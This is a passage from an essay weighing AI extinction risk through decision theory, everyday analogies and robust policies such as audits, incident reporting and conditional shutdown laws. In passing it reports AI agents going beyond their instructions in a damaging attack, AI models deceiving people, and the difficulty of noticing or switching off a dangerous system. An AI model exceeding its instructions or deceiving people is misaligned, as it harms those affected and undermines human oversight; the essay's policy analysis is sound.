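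Shulman and Thornley think advocates should leave this argument out of government policy because it could justify measures that voters would reject, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, since governments currently neglect measures that would be worthwhile for living citizens alone. They also think governments should build a few refuges if people care enough about the distant future to pay for them.

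## Decision rules that use no probability

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, or at least the amount by which a policy would change one. Decision theorists have also devised rules that require neither. An official using such a rule lists the available policies and the possible states of the world, writes down the loss for each combination, and compares the losses without considering how likely each state is.

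Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two steps for choosing a policy. An official first drops any policy that never does better than some other policy and sometimes does worse, a step nearly everyone accepts. The official must then choose among the remaining policies. No rule for this choice is best overall, because the policy that does best in one state of the world usually does badly in another.

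### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose AI will be either safe or catastrophic, and a government can ignore the danger, monitor AI development or halt it. The losses in the table are invented and in arbitrary units. A halt causes a loss of 100 if AI would have been safe, because people miss out on its benefits, and 50 if AI would have been catastrophic, because they miss out on fewer benefits.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is catastrophic | Worst loss | Largest regret |
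|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Monitor | 2 | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Halt | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Under maximin, short for maximising the minimum payoff, the government chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. The worst losses are 1,000, 400 and 100, so it chooses the halt.

Under minimax regret, a policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the policy that would have been best in hindsight. If AI is catastrophic, the halt is best, with a loss of 50, so ignoring the danger has a regret of 1,000 − 50 = 950. If AI is safe, ignoring the danger is best, and the halt has a regret of 100. The government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is again the halt.

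Both rules would give the same advice even if the probability of catastrophe were one in a billion. The expected loss from ignoring the danger would then be a millionth of a unit, but the government would pay about 100 units to avoid it.

The two rules can also lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and people could treat it with iron acetate. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about whether the lake would recover only if treated, recover anyway or die regardless. The worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17, compared with 12 for doing nothing, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. Treating the lake is the minimax regret choice, because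 a useless treatment adds only 5 to the loss, while withholding a treatment that works adds 7.

AI might also prove catastrophic whatever one government does, perhaps because another country builds the dangerous system. Suppose the losses in that state are 1,000 for ignoring the danger, 1,002 for monitoring and 1,100 for halting, and the government adds this state to the table. Under maximin, a supposedly cautious rule, the best policy then changes from halting to ignoring the danger, because every policy can now end in catastrophe and ignoring the danger has the smallest worst-case loss. Halting is still best under minimax regret.

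Some writers on precaution, including Chisholm and Clarke, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he defends maximin.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

An official may know too little to name one probability but enough to rule some out. A well-known experiment suggests that people treat such cases differently from ordinary gambles. In EconPort's version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a chosen colour is drawn. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also often prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow.

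No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Preferring red in the first choice implies that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins either bet in the second choice, so preferring the bet on black or yellow implies that black is more likely than red. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose in ways like this and do not want to change, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

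Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised this kind of behaviour in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). Under their rule, a person considers a set of probabilities, works out each option's lowest expected payoff across that set, and chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. The chance of drawing red is always one third, so a bet on red is worth $33. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet on black might be worth nothing. In the second choice, black or yellow is always worth $67, while red or yellow might be worth only $33. The rule therefore recommends red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, which are the choices that people make.

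In the two-state AI table, suppose officials agree only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%. The highest expected loss is 100 for ignoring the danger and about 42 for monitoring, both at 10%. For the halt, it is just under 100, at 0.1%. The rule chooses monitoring because its highest expected loss is the lowest of the three. If officials narrowed the range to a single number, the rule would be the same as comparing expected losses. If they widened it to 0 to 100%, the rule would be the same as maximin, which chooses the halt.

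With these losses, monitoring remains the choice whenever the top of the range is between about 0.3% and 25%. Officials therefore wouldn't have to decide whether to set the top at the superforecasters' 0.38% or Hubinger's 10%. But these limits depend on the invented losses, and someone who insists on a range up to 50% would choose a halt instead.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper that Gilboa co-wrote, also considers a stricter test, under which one option is preferable to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. For the range from 0.1% to 10%, monitoring is preferable to the halt under this test. Neither monitoring nor ignoring the danger is preferable to the other, because ignoring it does better at 0.1% and monitoring does better at 10%.

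Some economists think these rules are unnecessary. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability, because their choices imply one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars, strangers and mysterious noises that imply probabilities. This doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. A government's decision to permit AI likewise implies some probability of catastrophe, but that number may not reflect any knowledge of the odds.

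### Gardiner's conditions

Precautionary principles differ in how much they demand. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further, saying that people should take precautions and that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Neither says how plausible a threat must be for the principle to apply.

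The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned the idea into a more exact rule by limiting when people should use maximin. He asks the reader to imagine two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds would be foolish to take the first. Gardiner's version, which borrows from John Rawls's work on justice, applies when four conditions hold:

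1. People have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The other choices could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Extinction plainly meets the third condition, and the dispute over p(doom) suggests that AI meets the first. Whether the second is met depends on the policy. A programme to test AI models gives up almost nothing, so its supporters can easily accept the condition. A halt might give up medical treatments that a dying patient would care about a great deal. Some writers take the condition to mean that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, which would make a halt easier to justify. But the cautious choice must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a halt doesn't do that if people might then die from something AI could have prevented.

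*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for one formula and argues that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than his rule does. If so, a government could take precautions against AI without endorsing maximin, though it would still need some way to decide how much precaution to take.

### Sunstein's objection and a third state

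Sunstein's best-known criticism of precautionary principles is that precautions carry risks too. A government that must avoid anything that might cause serious harm may have to avoid the precaution as well, leaving it no permitted option. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and safety. Writers on precaution once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as standard cases for maximin, but he thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

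A third possible state in the invented table can represent his objection. In this state, a disaster is coming that only advanced AI would prevent, such as a pandemic for which AI would have designed a vaccine in time. Ignoring the dangers of AI then causes no loss, monitoring causes a loss of 50 because it slows development a little, and a halt causes a loss of 1,000.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is catastrophic | AI would have prevented a disaster | Worst loss | Largest regret |
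|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Monitor | 2 | 400 | 50 | 400 | 350 |
| Halt | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Monitoring is now the best option under both maximin and minimax regret, only because the government added a possibility to its list. The old losses are the same, and nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is. People who disagree about AI could therefore stop arguing about probabilities and have just as much to argue about in deciding what to list, since whoever decides that can largely determine which policy the rules favor.

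The choice also depends on the size of the losses. If the halt caused a loss of only 300 in the third state, both rules would still select it. Maximin rejects the halt once that loss exceeds 400, and minimax regret rejects it once the loss exceeds 350. The case for monitoring also assumes that it cuts the loss from catastrophe from 1,000 to 400. If monitoring did nothing to prevent the catastrophe and added its own loss of 2, minimax regret would select the policy of ignoring the danger. So although the rules don't require the probability of a catastrophe, they do require an estimate of how well each policy works.

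Ignoring probabilities can also mean ignoring useful information. If catastrophic AI had a probability of 50% and the preventable disaster had a probability of one in a million, the expected losses would be about 500 for ignoring the danger, 201 for monitoring and 75 for the halt. Maximin and minimax regret would still reject the halt because of the preventable disaster, even though it would almost certainly not happen.

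Sunstein nevertheless accepts a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by guarding against it. For example, a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein sees little reason for one if society can easily absorb the loss. When the worst case is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable even without probabilities.

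This is sensible advice, but it gives the firmest answers in the easiest cases, since hardly anyone needs a principle to justify a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice. Sunstein also warns that a society that spent heavily to eliminate one possible catastrophe might have nothing left for the others, or for very bad but non-catastrophic harms that had a 90% chance of happening. A halt to AI could use up much of what a country is willing to sacrifice, so the country would need to compare AI with the other dangers it could address instead.

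### The plausibility threshold

Whoever draws up the decision table has to leave out absurd possibilities. Otherwise an opponent of a halt could add an alien fleet that only AI can defeat, and a supporter could add one that will attack only if people build AI. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that precaution makes sense only against a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. Gardiner's fourth condition sets the same requirement.

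"Realistic" is hard to define without mentioning probability. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, distinguishes plausibility from probability. He wants scientific arguments for a threat, based on considerations such as coherence, precedent, analogy and precision, and he accepts that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. One step in AI extinction scenarios has fairly good precedent, because OpenAI's agents have already gone beyond their instructions in damaging ways. But the arguments for extinction are imprecise, because some of the people who fear it most decline to name a mechanism.

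Resnik's test avoids numbers, but a threat that people thought almost impossible could pass it. If the test were combined with maximin, that threat would get as much weight as one people expected to happen. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum probability, but that brings back the question of how likely the threat is, which the rules were supposed to avoid.

An official who uses a threshold still has to judge probability, but only which side of the threshold it falls on. If the threshold is one in a million, a forecaster who says 0.38% and one who says 10% agree that AI extinction belongs in the table. If it is 1%, they disagree, and the official still doesn't know whether to include it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this problem in the debate over whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. People disagree about what counts as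 a sign of consciousness and whether such signs even apply to AI. The paper argues that if they can't confidently place a system on one side of a probability threshold, they can't confidently apply a precautionary principle that depends on it.

A low threshold also admits more than one kind of disaster. Pandemics have killed millions of people, and AI might well help to stop the next one, so the third state in the table, the preventable disaster, would probably pass a threshold of one in a million. Anyone who wants to keep catastrophic AI in the table but exclude the preventable disaster has to argue that catastrophic AI is more plausible, which is in effect an argument about probability.

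### Precaution in recent writing on AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson makes one of the clearest cases for using maximin on AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies a precautionary strategy, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He says a majority of them put the chance of extinction or its functional equivalent at 10% or more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at most a bare majority of respondents gave an estimate that high.

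Tokson's two main arguments don't fit together well. He defends maximin because nobody can calculate the risk precisely, but he also says that experts can estimate it from precedents, such as invasive species wiping out native ones, and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If those estimates are any good, an official shouldn't ignore them, as maximin requires. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would suit him better because it lets the official use rough estimates without treating them as exact. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the lost innovation were likely to outweigh the harms.

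*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the argument to international law. It argues that because the scientific debate is unsettled, the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation, and that opponents use the same uncertainty as an excuse to ignore calls for action. That criticism is fair when people treat uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't help a government choose which regulation to adopt. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, counts the European Union's AI Act as an official use of the precautionary principle, so people already apply the label to measures far milder than a halt.

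*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025), a philosophical study of precaution, uses AI as an example of a choice in which people may be unable to settle even the values of the outcomes. Slowing AI research might help prevent extinction, or it might delay large improvements in millions of lives. This is also a problem for the table, because maximin requires people to agree on which outcomes are worse, and minimax regret also requires them to agree on how much worse.

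Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each state a degree of membership from 0 (impossible) to 1, instead of simply listing it or leaving it out. An official multiplies the regrets in each state by its degree and then applies minimax regret. Their examples concern medicine, climate and monetary policy, but the method also works on the AI table. Suppose the states in which AI is safe or catastrophic both have a degree of 1. The halt is then better if the preventable disaster has a degree below 0.35, and monitoring is better if the degree is above 0.35, because at 0.35 the halt's weighted regret (0.35 × 1,000) equals monitoring's largest regret of 350.

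The economists Dominitz and Manski say that these degrees are not probabilities. They don't have to add up to one, so an official can raise one without lowering another. But somebody still has to decide whether a preventable disaster deserves 0.2 or 0.5, and people who can't agree on p(doom) may find it just as hard to agree on these numbers. Dominitz and Manski leave open for future research whether decision makers would find them useful.

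Their scheme can also include a state that nobody has thought of. An official can't write down the losses in such a state but may be able to set limits on them. Dominitz and Manski use this to explain when unknown dangers could justify a precaution that looks worse when only the known states are counted. Suppose a government must choose between monitoring and halting, and all three known states have a degree of membership of 1. The halt's largest regret is 950, so unknown dangers would favour the halt only if their degree of membership, multiplied by the extra loss they might cause under monitoring, reached 950. At a degree of 0.5, the extra loss would have to be 1,900, nearly twice the largest loss in the table.

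The calculation also assumes that the nasty surprises would come from continuing to develop AI. Cowen expects many if AI is held back, too. If those could be just as bad, unknown dangers would give the government no reason to prefer a halt.

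## The toenail comparison and other analogies

Before a government can use a precautionary rule, somebody has to judge whether the danger of AI extinction is realistic or far-fetched. People often do this by comparing it with something more familiar, such as a toenail. The toenail comparison has no traceable author, so both versions below are invented examples.

In the dismissive version, someone who hears that the chance of AI killing everyone is "not zero" replies that the chance of a toenail killing everyone isn't zero either, and nobody wants a law about toenails. In the severity version, a patient has an ingrown toenail that certainly hurts and a chest pain that is probably harmless but might be fatal, and sensibly asks the doctor about the chest pain first.

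Each version relies on an unstated premise, and four questions help to find it:

1. Is there a mechanism that could cause the harm?
2. Is there evidence that separates this fear from the ones that anybody could invent?
3. Can people do anything about it?
4. What would that cost?

### A toenail that ends humanity

It is logically possible for the bacteria in an infected ingrown toenail to evolve into a plague that nobody survives. People who use this comparison to dismiss AI extinction scenarios are right that "this could happen" doesn't imply "we should act", which is the mistaken inference that Pascal's mugger exploits. People can invent any number of dangers whose probability isn't zero.

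The evidence that toenails are safe is extremely good. Humans have had them for some 300,000 years, about 83 billion toenails exist today, and nobody has ever traced a deadly epidemic to one. Superintelligence has no such record, because nobody has built it yet. Calling both risks "not zero" is accurate but leaves out this huge difference in how much people know. The comparison relies on the unstated premise that people who worry about AI have no better evidence than people who worry about toenails.

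There is also some evidence that AI systems can be dangerous. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a sign that the threats are mounting. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition but are still concerned. The attack is evidence only for an early step towards extinction, but there is no comparable evidence for toenails.

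The Los Angeles Times column mentions press reports of a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence against the toenail comparison, because lawyers put remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits. The warning therefore doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

A better dismissal identifies a gap in the case for worrying. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, the columnist Rich Lowry (2026) finds it hard to see how a rogue AI would kill everyone, since it would have to do something physical, such as launching missiles or releasing a virus. He thinks people could unplug an AI that lacked physical agency. He also doubts that anyone can stop AI development, because China might cheat on a deal and the United States will need AI to defend itself against other people's AI.

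Readers can check these claims, unlike the toenail joke. Unplugging a system, for example, requires somebody to notice what it is doing, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the July attack. Lowry is least convincing on AI's abilities. He points out that ChatGPT can get basic maths wrong, but AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a year earlier. He does accept that companies have much stronger models in their laboratories.

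### A toenail and a fatal illness

The severity version corrects the mistake of ranking problems by likelihood alone. Suppose treating the toenail would give the patient the equivalent of four healthy days. The chest pain has a 1% chance of being a condition that would shorten the patient's life by 20 years, or 7,300 days, and treatment would prevent half of that loss. Attending to the chest pain then gains an average of 1% × 50% × 7,300, or about 36 days, which is about nine times as much as treating the toenail.

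With other numbers, the doctor should treat the toenail first. If the chance of serious illness were one in 10,000, attending to the chest pain would gain less than half a day. If the chance were still 1% but treatment prevented only 1% of the loss, the gain would be about 0.7 days. The comparison therefore depends on the fatal illness being likely enough, and treatable enough, to be worth the doctor's time. Doctors can judge this because they have seen many patients with chest pain.

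The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses similar reasoning about AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He doesn't know how worried he should be, but he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Gowers argues that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation.

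The figure is correct if Tsimerman means 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 10% and mathematicians remove 0.1% of it, the expected number of lives saved is about 830,000. Either number would easily justify paying some mathematicians, but the argument assumes that their work would reduce the risk by that much, and the severity of extinction is not evidence of how much it would help. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI development would probably have a far bigger effect, especially in the short term.

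The severity version also assumes that the competing problem is trivial. Critics who want more attention for AI's present harms, such as job losses and pollution from data centres, would object to comparing them to a toenail problem. If the patient's other complaint would certainly take away a year of healthy life, and the doctor could cure it completely, it would take priority over the chest pain. Most patients don't have to choose, because a doctor can treat a toenail and order a heart test on the same morning. A government can likewise work on both present harms and extinction risk until money or attention runs short.

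Patients may also have several possibly fatal complaints at once. *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial in The Indian Express, jokes that AI will have to get in line behind nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves. Harford (2026) makes the point seriously in *The problem with P(doom)*, arguing that the most dangerous risks are the ones people neglect because they are worrying about something else.

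Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that he would worry far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. This comparison is fairer than the toenail one because it sets AI against another grave danger, although it concerns mass death and not extinction.

Broad and Metz themselves add that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the distribution. The claim presumably rests on counting lethal doses, and nobody has a way to deliver one to each of 8.3 billion people. Anthrax is a real weapon that could kill a great many people, but as an extinction scenario it is closer to the toenail example than it first appears.

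### Alien invasion

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, because a probability isn't credible on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

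The 80% example illustrates the common mistake of concluding that a risk is 10% because somebody said so. It doesn't show that AI is as unlikely to kill everyone as aliens are, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. The alien scenario has a vague mechanism, since a civilisation that could travel between stars could presumably destroy ours. But nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation, while the companies trying to build superintelligence publish their plans. In Scott Alexander's version, astronomers can see the starship coming, and that evidence alone makes an otherwise silly worry an emergency.

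People also have more control over AI than over an alien fleet, because AI exists only if people build it. A reader of the essay commented that AI therefore lacks the kind of baseline risk that an asteroid has. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, then consider how much a deflection would help. With AI, there would be no risk without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that.

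Two people who quote the same p(doom) may be imagining very different amounts of effort to prevent the catastrophe. But an official can still compare the risk under one policy with the risk under another, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless for AI extinction.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares AI extinction scenarios to Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. His company SpaceX has neither a vehicle that would make the journey nor a lander. The comparison is a useful warning against mistaking a precise date for a worked-out plan. But it assumes that somebody must deliberately build every necessary part, which is true of a Mars mission but not of an accident. It fits AI best where extinction would also require equipment that doesn't exist, such as robots that can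 keep power stations running without people.

### Failed prophecies and ant hills

Some people are sceptical of AI extinction scenarios because earlier predictions of doom failed. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer on politics and national security recalls hiding under a school desk to prepare for Soviet missiles, then hearing that nuclear winter or climate change would kill everyone. The climate deadlines in the article come from the writer's memory of popular alarm, and mainstream climate assessments never predicted human extinction within a decade. The writer is sceptical about the AI risk but doesn't think the earlier failures justify dismissing it.

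Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, supports that caution with an analogy to eighteenth-century doctors, who bled and purged their patients and took the credit whenever one recovered. Since patients survived every illness but their last, a doctor could point to a long list of apparent cures. People who dismiss extinction warnings can likewise point to a long record of being right, because they can be wrong only once.

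Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence of safety, as it was for particle colliders. But anyone who predicts extinction, even from toenails, could make the same defence, so it gives no reason to believe the prediction about AI. Orsi doesn't take talk of AI causing extinction within five to ten years very seriously. He is more concerned that people forget how bad a disaster can be without killing everyone.

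The American Conservative article also describes a popular analogy in which builders destroy an ant hill because it is on their construction site. Like Bostrom's paper clips, the analogy shows that a dangerous AI needn't be malicious. It implicitly assumes that the gap in power between AI and people would be as large as the gap between people and ants, and that AI would care as little about people as builders do about ants. But unlike the ants, people have a chance to design and test what might harm them. Ants also remain among the most numerous animals on Earth after thousands of years of human construction. The analogy therefore illustrates how an indifferent AI could kill people, but a separate argument is needed to show that it could cause extinction.

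### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

Axios compared a 10% p(doom) to a warning from Boeing. Almost everybody would refuse to board a plane if its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Most would still refuse if half the engineers said 10% and the other half said zero, which averages 5%. The comparison shows why it is a mistake to treat disagreement among experts as permission to go ahead.

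But the question is persuasive largely because of what people know about aviation. Planes crash in familiar ways, and about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Engineers who said 10% would be describing a plane a million times more dangerous than usual, so they must have found a fault, such as a crack in the wing. Hubinger has no normal accident rate to compare his figure with, and Hinton says anyone who gives such estimates is guessing.

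A passenger should probably stay off the plane even if an engineer admits that the 10% figure is a guess, because an airline is supposed to know that its planes are safe before it sells tickets. The comparison is most useful for showing who has the burden of proof, which doesn't depend on the 10% figure.

The question also makes refusing seem to have little downside. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying without treatment abroad and a 5% chance of dying with it. If the only available flight has a 10% chance of crashing, the patient should still board, because the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, compared with 70% at home. People who expect AI to cure diseases think humanity is partly in that position.

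In the plane analogy, a passenger who refuses to fly avoids the crash, but a country that stops building AI could still be harmed by a system that another country builds. Lowry's worry about China is a version of this concern. But the analogy also understates one objection to the risk, because airline passengers choose to fly, while AI companies expose everyone to the risk without asking.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Many think flying is more dangerous than driving, although the reverse is true. A comparison with a plane may therefore bring in some fear that has nothing to do with AI. If the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10%, fear of the plane would be reasonable. If they put it at one in 10 million, it would be sensible to board, because that is about the risk of an ordinary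 flight. Whether to board depends on the probability, which the comparison doesn't supply.

### Household insurance

Advocates of action can point out that people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. Suppose a family owns $500,000, including a house worth $400,000, and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing the house to fire. The expected loss is $400 a year. If the family feels each halving of its wealth as an equally bad blow, a common assumption in economics, it should be willing to pay up to about $800 a year for full insurance:

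$500,000 × (1 − 0.2^0.001) ≈ $804.

The 0.2 is the fraction of its wealth the family would have left after a fire. So it can be sensible to pay for protection against an unlikely loss, even if the loss never happens, and to pay more than the expected loss when the event would be ruinous.

Insurance, however, compensates people after a loss, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Insurers can pay claims because only a few customers lose their houses in a given year and the other customers' premiums cover the cost, whereas extinction would kill every customer at once.

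A government policy against AI extinction is more like a sprinkler system, which lowers the chance of the disaster. On the same assumptions, a sprinkler system that prevented a tenth of fires would be worth about $80 a year to an uninsured family, and one that didn't work would be worth nothing. Engineers can find out whether a sprinkler system works by setting fire to a test building, but nobody can run an equivalent test for a policy against extinction.

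Pricing the protection also requires a probability, which insurers can get from records of past fires. If the chance of fire were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the family should pay at most about $8 for full insurance. A family that knew only that the chance lay between those figures would know to accept an offer at $5 and reject one at $900, but not whether to accept one at $100.

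## Policies that do not depend on an agreed probability

Some AI policies are worth adopting whether the chance of extinction is 10% or close to zero, just as a family would do well to buy fire insurance for $5 without knowing its exact risk of fire. People who disagree about the probability can support these policies for different reasons, and a government can adopt them without deciding who is right.

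A policy is robust if it does acceptably well across the whole range of disputed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want p(doom) kept out of government. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose robustness as a better guide, preferring policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

### The robustness test

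Suppose a policy costs C and brings ordinary benefits B, such as fewer cyberattacks, which people would enjoy even if AI could never kill everyone. Suppose also that it removes a share r of the extinction risk p, and that extinction would be a loss of L. The policy's net value is then

B − C + r × p × L.

A policy's expected net benefit changes linearly with p, the probability of extinction, so an official needs to check only the lowest and highest probabilities in dispute. A disease-surveillance programme that costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of ordinary illness gains $2 billion even if p is zero, and a higher p can't reduce that gain as long as the programme doesn't add to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret". A $5 trillion restriction with no side benefits loses $5 trillion if p is zero, so it fails the check unless people find that loss acceptable.

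Policies can also fail when p is high, because they may increase the risk, making r negative. Suppose a government encourages companies to publish their models' weights, which brings $1 trillion in ordinary benefits but raises the extinction risk by a hundredth of its existing level. At $1 million per life, the value in the earlier break-even example, the added risk costs $83 million if p is one in a million and $8.3 trillion if p is 10%. The benefits far exceed the first figure but fall well short of the second, so a sceptic would strongly favour the policy and Hubinger would strongly oppose it.

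An official using this test can therefore leave p open but still needs a view on whether r is positive or negative.

### From research to a halt

The table applies the test to six policies, starting with those that impose the least.

| Policy | Main cost | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Up to $10 billion in Shulman and Thornley's programme | More reliable AI products | Might find a way to control superintelligence, perhaps too late |
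| Incident reporting | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | A record of ordinary failures | Early warning, if somebody notices the incident |
| Independent evaluation and audit | Access for outsiders, and weeks of delay | Fewer security faults and false claims | Could stop a dangerous release, if the tests detect the danger |
| Defences against pathogens and cyberattack | Part of the same programme's $400 billion | Fewer outbreaks and break-ins | Closes some routes to extinction but not all |
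| Conditional limits | Little until something triggers them | An occasional false alarm | Can stop a system that people catch in time |
| A halt | Lost medical and economic benefits | Almost all waste | Possibly the largest reduction, if every country complies |

If the risk is negligible, safety research wastes little more than the money spent on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want more such research, including work on neglected questions such as how criminals use AI. Its value is less certain if the risk is serious, because research that makes models easier to sell could also bring more dangerous ones sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment work has been important in selling language models. Research on detecting deception seems less likely to have this effect.

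Incident reporting costs little, but its value depends on what counts as an incident. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the incident would have to happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face. That attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not require anyone to report a similar one.

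Evaluators and auditors can catch ordinary faults, so their work has some value whatever the probability of extinction. If a model does pose an extinction risk, however, they could do harm by giving false reassurance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. This is a strong objection to treating a passed test as permission to proceed, but a much weaker one to testing itself, since a failed test would still be useful.

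Defences against pathogens and cyberattacks come closest to being worthwhile whether or not AI threatens extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about bioweapons is already online, so a laboratory supplier that screens suspicious orders protects people whether or not the buyer had help from an AI. Google has used language models to find faults in open-source software before attackers do. If AI does threaten extinction, better disease defences would reduce the risk from pathogens, which RAND couldn't rule out as a route to extinction, but they wouldn't stop a system that found another route.

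A conditional limit restricts AI only after a specified event. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a covered incident. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue minimum could owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The limit causes little disruption beyond the occasional false alarm if the risk is negligible, but it works against a grave risk only if the trigger comes early enough and the off switch still works.

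A halt fails the test if the risk is negligible, although the size of the loss depends on why the risk is negligible. A permanent ban on building superintelligence would prevent nothing if nobody could build one, but it might forfeit an enormous benefit if people could build one and it would be harmless. The Standard reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also stop companies from modifying or fine-tuning the advanced systems they already have. That might delay even the retraining that makes a model safer.

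The scope of the permanent ban is also hard to define. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when a system that already beats people at many tasks has crossed that line.

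### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. AI faces extra delays in uses where errors can do serious harm, since hospitals and banks want proof that a system is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

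This is also their answer to Bostrom's paper-clip thought experiment. If a robot stole paper clips because someone told it to hurry, people would soon stop using it, long before anybody gave it control of a factory. They accept that AI models sometimes deceive people, but they treat deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

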